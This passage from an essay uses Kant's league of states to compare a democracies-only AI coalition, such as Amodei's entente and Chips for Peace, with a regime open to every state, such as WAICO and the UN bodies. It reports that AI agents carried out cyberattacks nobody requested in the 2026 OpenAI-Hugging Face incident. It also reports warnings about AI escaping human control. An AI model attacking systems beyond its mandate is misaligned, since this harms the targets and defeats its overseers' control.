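Cavallar finds the same worry in Hegel, who wrote that a federation "must generate opposition and create an enemy". Hegel mentions the Holy Alliance, the union of monarchs formed in 1815, and Cavallar suggests that Hegel may have had this kind of limited federation in mind. Daniele Archibugi cites the Cold War as evidence that two opposing federations make any conflict more dangerous.

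Kant also makes a version of this argument, but about coercive unions. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he fears that a worldwide state of states would be too large to govern or to protect all its members. Kleingeld explains that several smaller ones would not solve the problem, because they would still be in a state of nature with one another. Kant writes that the state of war would continue if even one party remained in the state of nature and could physically affect another.

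The objection does not apply to every league with outsiders. Kant's own league starts with one republic and spreads, so it would also be incomplete for a long time. Hurrell's sentence is about whether the federation *can* become universal. Defenders of a republics-only league can reply that theirs can, because more states may become republics. But an outsider could join an open league just by deciding to, whereas to join theirs it would have to change its constitution, possibly through a revolution, with a powerful bloc on its border.

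Open membership does not prevent blocs either. Nobody may force a state to join, and a great power might stay out and gather allies. Hegel's remark would then apply even to a league that had refused nobody. The bloc argument is strongest when a state wants to join and the members' rule keeps it out. How serious that exclusion is depends on whether states can become republics while outside the league.

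### Whether states can reform outside the league

Cavallar argues that despotisms often cannot reform while they remain outside a league, so a league that excludes them would defeat its own purpose. He relies most on the seventh proposition of *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), where Kant writes that the problem of a perfect civil constitution depends on the problem of lawful relations between states, and that no one can solve the first without solving the second. If this is right, republics that keep despotisms in the state of nature until they reform help preserve the conditions that prevent reform.

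The proposition supports a weaker conclusion than Cavallar draws from it. Kleingeld shows that Kant later changed his view of which problem comes first. The federation in Kant's 1784 essay is also stronger than a voluntary league. In the passage Kleingeld quotes, it protects even the smallest state through "a united power" and decisions under common laws. So Kant was not promising that a voluntary league would make good constitutions possible.

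Cavallar's argument does not need the 1784 version, however. By 1795 Kant thought that a finished republic and lawful relations abroad depended on each other. If so, requiring states to be finished republics before they join would be circular, because they would already need to have what the league is supposed to help them achieve.

A less demanding entry test would avoid this circle. Kant writes of a *perfect* constitution, and no actual state has one. A league could instead require elections, a representative legislature and a separate executive, which states can acquire while in danger. France became a republic and then fought a large alliance of monarchies, and Kant admired the result. The reform argument is therefore a good objection to a league that requires perfect republics, but a weaker one to a league that requires ordinary republics.

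Cavallar finds further support in Kant's *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), also known as *The Conflict of the Faculties*. Kant says there that a people with extended territories in Europe may feel that only a monarchy can preserve it "between powerful neighbors". He does not name Prussia, but the description fits, since Prussia had scattered possessions, such as Ansbach, Kleve and Mark, and faced possible wars with France, Austria and Russia. Cavallar uses Kant's theory of duties to explain why a threatened monarchy may put off reform until its situation is safer. A state has a strict duty to preserve itself, but its duty to reform leaves it some choice about when.

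The political theorist Iring Fetscher suspected that Kant wrote the passage to pacify the Prussian censor. This is plausible, because Kant is defending Prussians who sympathised with the French Revolution against the accusation that they were conspirators. Cavallar replies that the passage also agrees with the rest of Kant's theory, which lets states postpone some duties. But Kant does not let states postpone them indefinitely, and he mocks the emperor Augustus for promising to act on a date that did not exist. Under this rule, a ruler who cites foreign threats every year but never prepares any reform would have no excuse.

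Kant adds a remark that complicates Cavallar's use of the passage. He says that a people under a monarchy may be attached to its constitution because that constitution becomes safer as more other nations become republics. Kant attributes this safety to the monarchy's republican neighbours and does not mention a league. The passage supports the claim that danger can excuse delay, but not the claim that membership would remove the danger.

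Cavallar also acknowledges that international anarchy can bring about reform as well as block it. This can happen when states have to compete, which is how Doyle and Huntley expect republics to spread. He thinks that reform at home can calm relations abroad, as Gorbachev's did at the end of the Cold War, and that international institutions can make reform easier. We cannot tell from Kant's texts which of these effects is strongest, so finding out whether membership helps a despotism to reform requires looking at how actual institutions have worked.

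### The charge of surrender to realism

Cavallar reports that Tesón considers a position like Cavallar's an almost complete surrender to realism. Realists hold that states in an anarchic world pursue power and security more or less regardless of how they are governed. If republics and despotisms sit in the same congress with the same rights, Kant's demand for just government may seem to have no influence on foreign policy.

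Cavallar's only direct reply is a footnote saying that Tesón resembles the "despotic moralist" whom Kant criticises for acting against political prudence. This counter-accusation does not show that Tesón is wrong, but the rest of Cavallar's article contains a better answer. He says that Kant does not make despotic rule legitimate by accepting that republics must find a way to live with it. Members can still protest against another government's abuses and impose economic sanctions, as long as they do not use force. Every state also keeps its duty to become a republic. Kant differs from realists such as Kenneth Waltz, who explain war mainly by anarchy, because he thinks that bad constitutions cause it too.

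It is harder to explain why a despotism should count as a moral person at all. Caranti argues that a state's moral personality rests on the freedom of its citizens. Kant connects moral personality to the original contract, without which he thinks no right over a people is conceivable. It seems strange that a ruler who denies his subjects' freedom could claim protection based on that freedom.

The most promising reply is that the protection belongs to the people organised as a state, not to the ruler. Kleingeld stresses that Kant does not regard a state's rights as independent of the rights of the individuals in it. A despot's subjects also suffer when a neighbour invades, and they may lose whatever legal order they have. Membership can therefore be in their interest even if they have no say in it. But the despot still speaks for them in the congress. Anyone who defends the open-membership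 reading has to accept this for the sake of peace, and Tesón is right that it is a real drawback.

### Regimes that destroy their own legal order

Cavallar himself makes an exception for totalitarian regimes. He places constitutions on a continuum from the ideal republic to totalitarian systems. Many governments deny their people certain rights, but he argues that a totalitarian regime denies that part of the population are persons with rights at all. Its victims no longer live under a shared legal order. They are in a state of nature with their own government, so they owe it nothing and may use force against it to establish a lawful condition. Cavallar, who draws here on Leslie Mulholland's work on Kant, gives Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union as examples.

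Such a regime loses its moral personality. Other states then have no duties to the government but still have duties to the people, who keep their territory and their right to form a new commonwealth. Cavallar uses this argument mainly to justify intervention against genocide and massacres. He also applies it to membership, saying in passing that the rule against discriminating between states does not cover totalitarian regimes.

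Cavallar admits that this goes beyond Kant's text, though he thinks it follows Kantian principles. It goes well beyond the text, since Kant believed that even a bad constitution was better than none, and in *The Contest of Faculties* he denies that the people of a monarchy may claim a right to change its constitution. His one exception to the rule against interference is for a state that has split in two and fallen into anarchy, with nobody in control. A totalitarian government has, if anything, too much control, and its rule is anarchy only in the sense that some of its subjects have no law to protect them.

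It is also unclear who should decide that a regime has crossed the line. Kant writes that neither side in a war can declare the other an unjust enemy, since this would require a judge, and states in the state of nature do not have one. The same problem arises if each state may decide for itself that another has lost its moral personality. A government looking for a reason to invade could call its enemy totalitarian. A decision by the league would be less arbitrary, although its members have interests of their own. The problem is less serious when the league is only deciding whether to admit a state, because wrongly refusing a state does less damage than wrongly invading it.

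Most readers will want some exception of this kind, but it weakens the claim that a state's internal affairs never matter in international law. The league then has a very low threshold for membership instead of none. Cavallar is also inconsistent about how low it is. He usually excludes only totalitarian regimes, but at one point he says that the league can admit despotic states that follow the spirit of republicanism, as Kant thought Frederick's Prussia did to some extent. Many governments would pass the first test and fail the second, such as an ordinary dictatorship that murders no minorities but has no intention of reforming. The argument from unavoidable contact supports the first test, because such a dictatorship can threaten its neighbours as much as a reforming one can.

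### How much of the republics-only reading survives

The legal thesis, which makes republican government a condition of membership, is wrong. Kant explicitly opens the league to every neighbouring state, and no passage cited by the thesis's supporters is equally explicit. Excluding a willing neighbour would also leave both sides in the state of nature that the league exists to end.

The historical thesis is stronger, though not in its usual form. Kant did not expect only republics to join. According to Kleingeld, he thought war would become so expensive and destructive that states would enter the league out of self-interest, which applies equally to a despot who can weigh his losses. But he did expect the most likely founder to be a republic. He also thought peace would be incomplete until every state was a republic, and Caranti points out that even then a voluntary league could not guarantee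 peace. Republics may therefore start the league without waiting for others, but they may not exclude a neighbour willing to accept its terms.

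## The case for an AI coalition of democracies

Democracies that set up an AI regime without waiting for other states would be doing what Kant expected of the league's first members, provided they admitted any state willing to accept their terms. Most advocates of such a coalition have a different rationale. They argue that the world will be safer if democracies hold the most capable systems and decide which other states get access to them. American foreign-policy scholars had already proposed a similar union for security in general.

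### The concert of democracies

*Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006), John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter's final report for a Princeton project on American national security, proposed a Concert of Democracies. The concert would institutionalise the peace between democracies that Doyle had described. A state could join by pledging not to use force against other members, holding regular multiparty elections, guaranteeing rights that independent courts enforce, and accepting a responsibility to protect its people from atrocities. If states failed to reform the United Nations, the concert could authorise military action by a supermajority vote. Some of the interventions it might approve would violate Kant's fifth preliminary article as Caranti reads it.

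In *Democracies of the World, Unite* (2007), Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay proposed a stricter test that would admit only countries where a return to autocracy had become practically unthinkable. They estimated that about sixty countries qualified.

Thomas Carothers, who studies democracy promotion, replied in *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008) that democracies do not share enough interests to act together on a wide range of issues. He also expected many governments to see a league proposed so soon after the invasion of Iraq as an American instrument. He preferred smaller, more flexible partnerships. The proposed concert was never formed.

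Carothers's objection is weaker against a coalition with a single purpose. Its members would have to agree about chips, testing and security, but could still disagree about trade or the Middle East. The coalition could also start with far fewer than sixty states, because only a handful of countries make advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

### Amodei's entente

The best-known proposal for an AI coalition of democracies comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, develop the technology quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Its members would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for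 support in promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually accept the same bargain and stop competing.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, describes the coalition in more detail. It would begin with ideologically aligned democracies, which would remain sovereign. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves, and defend each other with AI and against it. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and members would try to increase the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. Even if it does not, he thinks the coalition will put democracies in the best position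 to contain repressive regimes.

Amodei's standards for members cover how a state treats its own people. Members must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. Under these safeguards, autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, and anyone facing adverse government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A ruler whom no court or legislature can overrule could hardly provide these safeguards. The standards require something close to the separation of powers that Kant wanted in a republic, although Amodei does not say that members must be democracies.

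By September 2026, AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan in response. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this was possible and they could verify compliance. The steps need not come strictly in this order. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan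 a Cold War script*).

Amodei keeps this position on China in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while maintaining export controls, and he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also backs three bills on chips and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

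In the 2026 essays, China would stay outside the coalition but might still make agreements with it. An AI regime that limits the most serious dangers could therefore include China, even if the group that shares chips does not.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it would gain if governments kept chips from its competitors. Stan quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who points out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models, and a centre at Fudan University has examined the commercial and political motives behind the June essay. Amodei's arguments may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for support for them from people who have less to gain.

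### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI proposed a coalition that depends less on military superiority. The proposal is modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about peaceful use and safety. The United States and its democratic allies would lead the coalition because they control the supply of advanced chips.

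Participating states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home and sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also commit to preventing non-members from undercutting the rules, and could do so through export controls on chips and on cloud computing, which gives customers remote access to chips. States that complied with the rules would get access to chips.

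O'Keefe's condition for access concerns what a state does with AI, whereas Amodei's standards also concern how it governs. O'Keefe therefore comes closer to Kant's league. The nuclear precedent also supports wide membership. Eisenhower's speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States used its nuclear lead to shape the agency but still included its main rival, the Soviet Union, as a founding member in 1957.

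### Why start with democracies

Limits on AI burden a country's own people. A government may have to block a useful product, send inspectors into private companies, or delay a system that would have found new medicines. One argument for a democratic coalition is that only governments answerable to their citizens have the right to impose these burdens. This extends Tesón's argument and has the same weakness, since a despot's promise to limit dangerous AI would usually benefit his subjects. The argument gives a better reason for a democracy's citizens to accept the coalition's rules, since they can vote out the government that agreed to them. It is weaker for people in Vietnam or Egypt, who cannot vote out the coalition governments that would decide which chips they may buy.

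It should also be easier to check whether open societies follow the rules, because journalists, courts, opposition parties and whistleblowers can expose a government or company that breaks them. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and they seem more likely to work in a country where they can publish what they find. For example, the evaluation group METR published an investigation after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

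The advantage of openness does not extend to military work. Amodei's coalition would maintain classified computing power and share AI-driven intelligence, and the press and voters in member states could see little of either. An outside state would have most reason to fear these secret programmes. Openness also helps members check one another, but it does not help them detect a secret project in a country outside the coalition.

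Amodei's main argument concerns what authoritarian states could do with advanced AI. He describes a future system as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with ten million each working on military strategy, making drones, designing weapons and analysing intelligence. He thinks a country even three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. AI could also help a government watch and control its people so closely that they could never remove it. In May 2026, Anthropic likewise concluded that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI.

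In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need to defend themselves but finds the argument incomplete. One country may have the best model while another has more robots, factories or trained engineers, and the best model in September may not be the best in October. Model capabilities matter militarily only if they create a specific gap, such as an ability to attack systems the other side cannot defend or repair. Amodei could answer that sufficiently powerful AI would close the other gaps too, by designing the robots and running the factories. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

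A democracy could use the same power against its own people. Amodei accepts this, and wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying citizens' data for bulk surveillance. The magazine Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, because it considers the American government itself dangerous. Safeguards at home are a good reply if democracies adopt them before they acquire the power, but so far Amodei has only proposed them.

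Advocates also expect a small group of similar governments to agree on stricter rules than a large and mixed one would. Amodei thinks aligned democracies will be "naturally amenable to joining", but the reaction to the September essay does not support this. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days President Trump had called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, and that European governments had said halting AI was not an option. Amodei had not asked anyone to halt, so the European governments were partly rejecting something he had not proposed. The White House later produced an Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of AI companies signed (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. This was progress within one country, but it did not show that several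 democracies could agree on a limit.

### The charge that a coalition starts a race

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, answered Amodei's first essay within days. His reply, *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy harms American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The coalition can succeed only if it builds artificial general intelligence first and then keeps control of it, but Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a race leaves too little time to find out. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race because both sides lose control if either finishes.

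Amodei has since moved some way towards this view. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale up quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down so that work on safety could catch up. But according to Bauschard, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows.

So the size of the lead matters. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and considers this more important than a lead of a few months in research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A slowdown might therefore do little to weaken the US position. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong, for example if China pooled its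 computing power and the United States could not.

This is a good answer to the claim that a coalition cannot risk being careful. But the lead depends partly on keeping chips from China, which gives China a reason to try harder to catch up. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that China now had one company that could build models at or near the frontier, alongside three to five in the United States. He saw this as a reason for stricter controls, though a sceptic could conclude that controls do not stop determined competitors.

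China's reaction to the September essay supports the same conclusion. The commerce ministry called it further proof of American "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry treated a company executive's essay as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise expect China to refuse any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place. Amodei hopes that the coalition's lead will bring China to an agreement, but if Goldstein and Salib are right, a coalition that insists on keeping its lead will not get one.

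Bauschard also worries that the race could cause a war. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research division of *Foreign Policy*, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects before the advantage became lasting. The hotline that Amodei praises could prevent misunderstandings about an accident, but it would not help if China correctly concluded that it was about to fall permanently behind.

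Tegmark's charge therefore remains serious, although it applies more to the 2024 entente than to the 2026 plan. A coalition can reduce the danger by slowing itself down and by offering its rival an agreement on equal terms, but such an offer conflicts with the aim of staying ahead.

### Export controls and Kant's ban on interference

All of these plans use chips as leverage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, described access to advanced chips and the tools to make them as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Whether this pressure breaches Kant's fifth preliminary article depends on whether withholding chips counts as force.

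Refusing to sell advanced chips to another state does not by itself violate Kant's principles. Kant thought China and Japan could rightly turn European traders away, so a state may presumably also refuse to sell. Cavallar also allows economic sanctions against a government that abuses its people. And a refusal to sell chips leaves the other state's institutions as they were.

However, the purpose of the pressure matters. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade with China to win a deal that slows AI development in both countries. This is harsh, but it concerns what China does to others and lets it keep its constitution. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a more ambitious use of the same leverage. The democracies would offer China the civilian benefits of AI if it stopped its aggression towards its neighbours. AI could then defeat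 Chinese censorship, so that citizens could learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Kant would not object to the offer. Defeating a government's censorship from abroad is different because it is an attempt, though a nonviolent one, to change how another country is governed.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. If this means sabotage, it would breach Kant's fifth preliminary article, which forbids forcible interference in another state's government, and resemble the incitement to treason that he forbids even in wartime. A government that expected such treatment would have little reason to let the coalition's inspectors into its data centres.

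Controls also affect countries that are not rivals, because the coalition has to stop them from passing chips on to rivals. An American rule that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes covered sales of the most powerful chips to every country. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips. Most other countries fell between these two groups. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. If it had stayed in force, many states that threatened nobody would have been subject to terms they had no part in setting.

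Even lawful pressure can conflict with the purpose of Kant's league. Controls that the coalition would lift once a state accepted verified limits could help bring that state under common rules. But if the coalition meant to keep them whatever the state did, it would be choosing to leave a willing neighbour in the international state of nature. O'Keefe's plan avoids this problem by making access depend on compliance. Amodei's could avoid it only by letting a non-democratic state that accepted the safety rules obtain chips without also meeting the standards on domestic government.

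### Existing bodies with selective membership

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, provides some evidence of how selective groups behave. Its members worked with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, to negotiate a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. After that, a state that took no part in the negotiations needs an invitation to join, and every existing party must consent. A single party could therefore block China's entry even if China accepted all the terms.

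Even this group did not agree on strict rules. The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It binds public authorities, but each state may either apply the same obligations to private companies or deal with them by other measures. Private companies build most frontier systems, so the convention leaves the greatest dangers largely to national governments. This is evidence against the idea that like-minded states naturally agree on stricter rules, though the convention was meant to protect human rights, not to limit how capable AI becomes.

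The international network of AI safety institutes, which links government bodies that test AI models, is more practical. When it first met in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China. The institutes have tested models together to make their methods more consistent, but they cannot bind governments or stop a company from training a system. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain took over as coordinator.

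Both bodies include states that are not democracies. Azerbaijan belongs to the Council of Europe, and one party has governed Singapore since before its independence. American arrangements for sharing AI technology are even less selective about how partners govern. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes how Israel and Qatar, a monarchy, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. Voters cannot hold these monarchies to account, and outsiders cannot easily check what they do. The United States seems willing to share chips with governments it considers friendly, so a real coalition might exclude China as a rival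 but admit other autocracies as partners.

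## The case for an AI regime open to every state

Supporters of an AI regime open to every state think the rivalry between the United States and China is the best reason to include China. They argue that AI's dangers cross borders, that rules made without a major power will not bind it, and that people exposed to those dangers have a claim to be heard.

### Dangers that cross borders

AI systems from several companies got out of hand in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents involving models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council how his team had defended itself. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), the safeguards on closed American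 models blocked the team's requests for help, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

A coalition of democracies has little control over models like Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places the model among the top three on one performance index, and anyone can download and modify it. The coalition could have made Kimi K3 harder to train by withholding chips. But export controls cannot withdraw a model once it is public, and only the Chinese government could have forbidden Moonshot to publish it. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with several companies whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. A regime that included China could ask its government to base such decisions on safety.

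Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, suggests that the strongest argument for involving more states is that a regime will have to be global to be effective. He compares AI with climate change and pandemics, where every state benefits from the others' efforts and is tempted to leave the work to them. He also compares it with terrorism and cybercrime, where offenders can move or hide their location. Companies can also move to countries with looser rules.

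These comparisons support different conclusions. If most large emitters cut their emissions, the climate benefits even though some states do nothing. But a criminal group with a dangerous model may need only one country that leaves it alone. Chesterman also points out that a few firms in a few countries control the chips, cloud computing and model development on which frontier AI depends. This makes including the United States and China essential, and including Lesotho much less important. His argument therefore supports including China better than it supports including every state. How many states a regime must cover depends on which danger it is meant to prevent.

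*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from a Chinese-led group with a Cambridge researcher as co-leader, goes further, arguing that single countries cannot contain AI's risks and that no country can escape them. It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles these figures from news reports, so part of the rise probably reflects more attention from journalists. More than 60 per cent of the incidents concerned security, rights, privacy, transparency or accountability, and national laws can deal with many of those. The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence for the paper's argument, because they involved systems acting on other organisations' computers without permission.

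### Rules that a major power did not make

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a coalition can pressure an outsider but cannot put it under an obligation. Kant's principle of equality holds that nobody can bind another by a law without also being bound by it. The principle concerns citizens, but governments apply a similar one to each other.

Supporters of open membership expect failure if a coalition writes the rules first and invites China to sign them later, which is roughly the order of Amodei's three steps. A government that helps write a rule can remove the parts it could never accept and defend the rest at home as its own policy. If a rival wrote the rule, officials who want to follow it have to explain why they are taking the rival's instructions. China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as an American attempt at domination, which suggests how Beijing would receive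 rules it had not helped write.

An open regime can give a major power the opportunity to accept common rules, but participation does not guarantee that it will. The United States has a vote in the UN General Assembly and a veto in the Security Council, and both bodies have discussed AI. Yet Roytburg reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

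### Who has a claim to be heard

In 2024 a UN advisory body checked which states belonged to the seven most important international AI initiatives outside the UN. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, reports that only the G7 members belonged to all seven, while a hundred other states belonged to none. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant initiatives.

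People in the other states will still use AI systems, compete with them for work and be harmed by their failures. Kant thought that all who can affect one another should live under some common law. By this principle, a country can have a claim to help govern frontier AI even if it does not build it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reached the same conclusion in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

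States without frontier AI also want different things from the rules. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as a criticism of American export controls. For a poor country, being unable to buy chips may be a more immediate harm than an AI that escapes human control. If only the countries that make chips write the rules, none of them has a strong reason to raise the problem of access.

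Tesón would object that the claim to be heard belongs to people, and that a government they did not choose cannot make it for them. This is a good objection to giving every government an equal vote out of fairness to its people. But excluding the government does not give its people a voice either. Being heard also does not require a vote, let alone a veto. A regime could consult every state and leave decisions to a smaller group, so this argument supports wide participation more clearly than equal power.

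### Chinese arguments for equal participation

China's official position starts from equality between states. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. "Social system" includes whether a state is a democracy or a one-party state, so this principle rules out a membership test like Amodei's. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, praised China's plan for a new AI organisation because it imposed no "ideological preconditions", unlike some Western-led processes. At the organisation's launch in July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity and to prevent a new "historical injustice".

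This position resembles Cavallar's argument that no state may claim a right against others that it denies to them. It also suits China, which would fail any democratic test and sells or gives away the models these countries would use. China's self-interest does not make the argument wrong, just as Anthropic's commercial interests do not make Amodei's argument wrong.

Chinese leaders increasingly describe the dangers of AI in terms that Western safety researchers use. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest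 language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. If the party's leaders believe it, China has its own reason to accept limits, and a regime doesn't have to rely on goodwill or American pressure.

An essay is not a commitment, though, and people can use similar words for different aims. Chatham House notes that "human control" in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the internet. Chinese and American officials who signed a promise to keep AI under human control might disagree about which humans should control it, but they could still cooperate against an AI that nobody controls.

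The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *All under Heaven* (English edition 2021) that Kant's peace can work only among states with similar political systems and values. It therefore offers no answer to the clash between civilisations that Samuel Huntington predicted, because it leaves out the states most likely to fight. Zhao's alternative is *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea of a political order that includes the whole world and so has no foreigners to treat as enemies.

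Zhao's criticism applies to Doyle's union of liberal states, where Doyle expects peace only among members, but not to Kant's own league if any neighbouring state may join. On that reading, Kant and Zhao agree that peace must include states that differ, and Zhao's worry is close to Hurrell's objection that a limited federation only rearranges the units within anarchy.

Kant and Zhao differ about what should hold such states together. Kant relies on a voluntary congress of sovereign states. Zhao thinks that sovereign states pursuing their own interests can never produce a world order, so he wants institutions that start from the interests of the world as a whole. His historical model is the Zhou dynasty, about three thousand years ago, in which many small states recognised one central court. The political scientist William Callahan has objected that Zhao's system would replace Western hegemony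 with a Chinese one. Zhao denies that any particular nation must occupy the centre, though his model does have a centre. An AI regime open to every state would face the same suspicion if one country hosted it, paid for it and supplied its technology.

### What the existing bodies can do

Britain invited China to the summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski) and promised to work together to understand the risks. The declaration created no obligations or organisation, but it showed that a Chinese government would sign a statement about catastrophic risk alongside Western governments.

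The summits that followed moved away from safety. Chesterman writes that many who attended the 2025 meeting in Paris, renamed the AI Action Summit, described it as more of a trade show. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Bletchley and Paris give little support to the assumption that democracies participate willingly and authoritarian states reluctantly.

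Two United Nations bodies on AI began work in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a place to discuss the subject. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that neither body can make binding law and that no one at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Governments could have created something stronger at a UN summit in 2024, but Chesterman recalls that there was "no appetite and even less money" for it.

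China has founded the only new intergovernmental organisation for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project on Chinese standards, lists eight more that joined soon afterwards. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include autocracies such as Russia, Iran and Belarus, and states that hold competitive elections, such as Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal.

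As Magliveras describes the agreement, any state may apply and there are no membership criteria. The members' council decides on applications by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. This is less than the right to join that Kant gives every neighbour of his league, since the council could reject an applicant without giving a reason. But the agreement is far more open than the Council of Europe's AI convention, under which one existing party can block a newcomer.

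WAICO's powers are modest and cover only civilian AI. It is meant to train officials and engineers, match countries that need AI services with those that supply them, encourage open-source software and coordinate technical standards. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first member to approve it. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules, but none of its stated functions would let it inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

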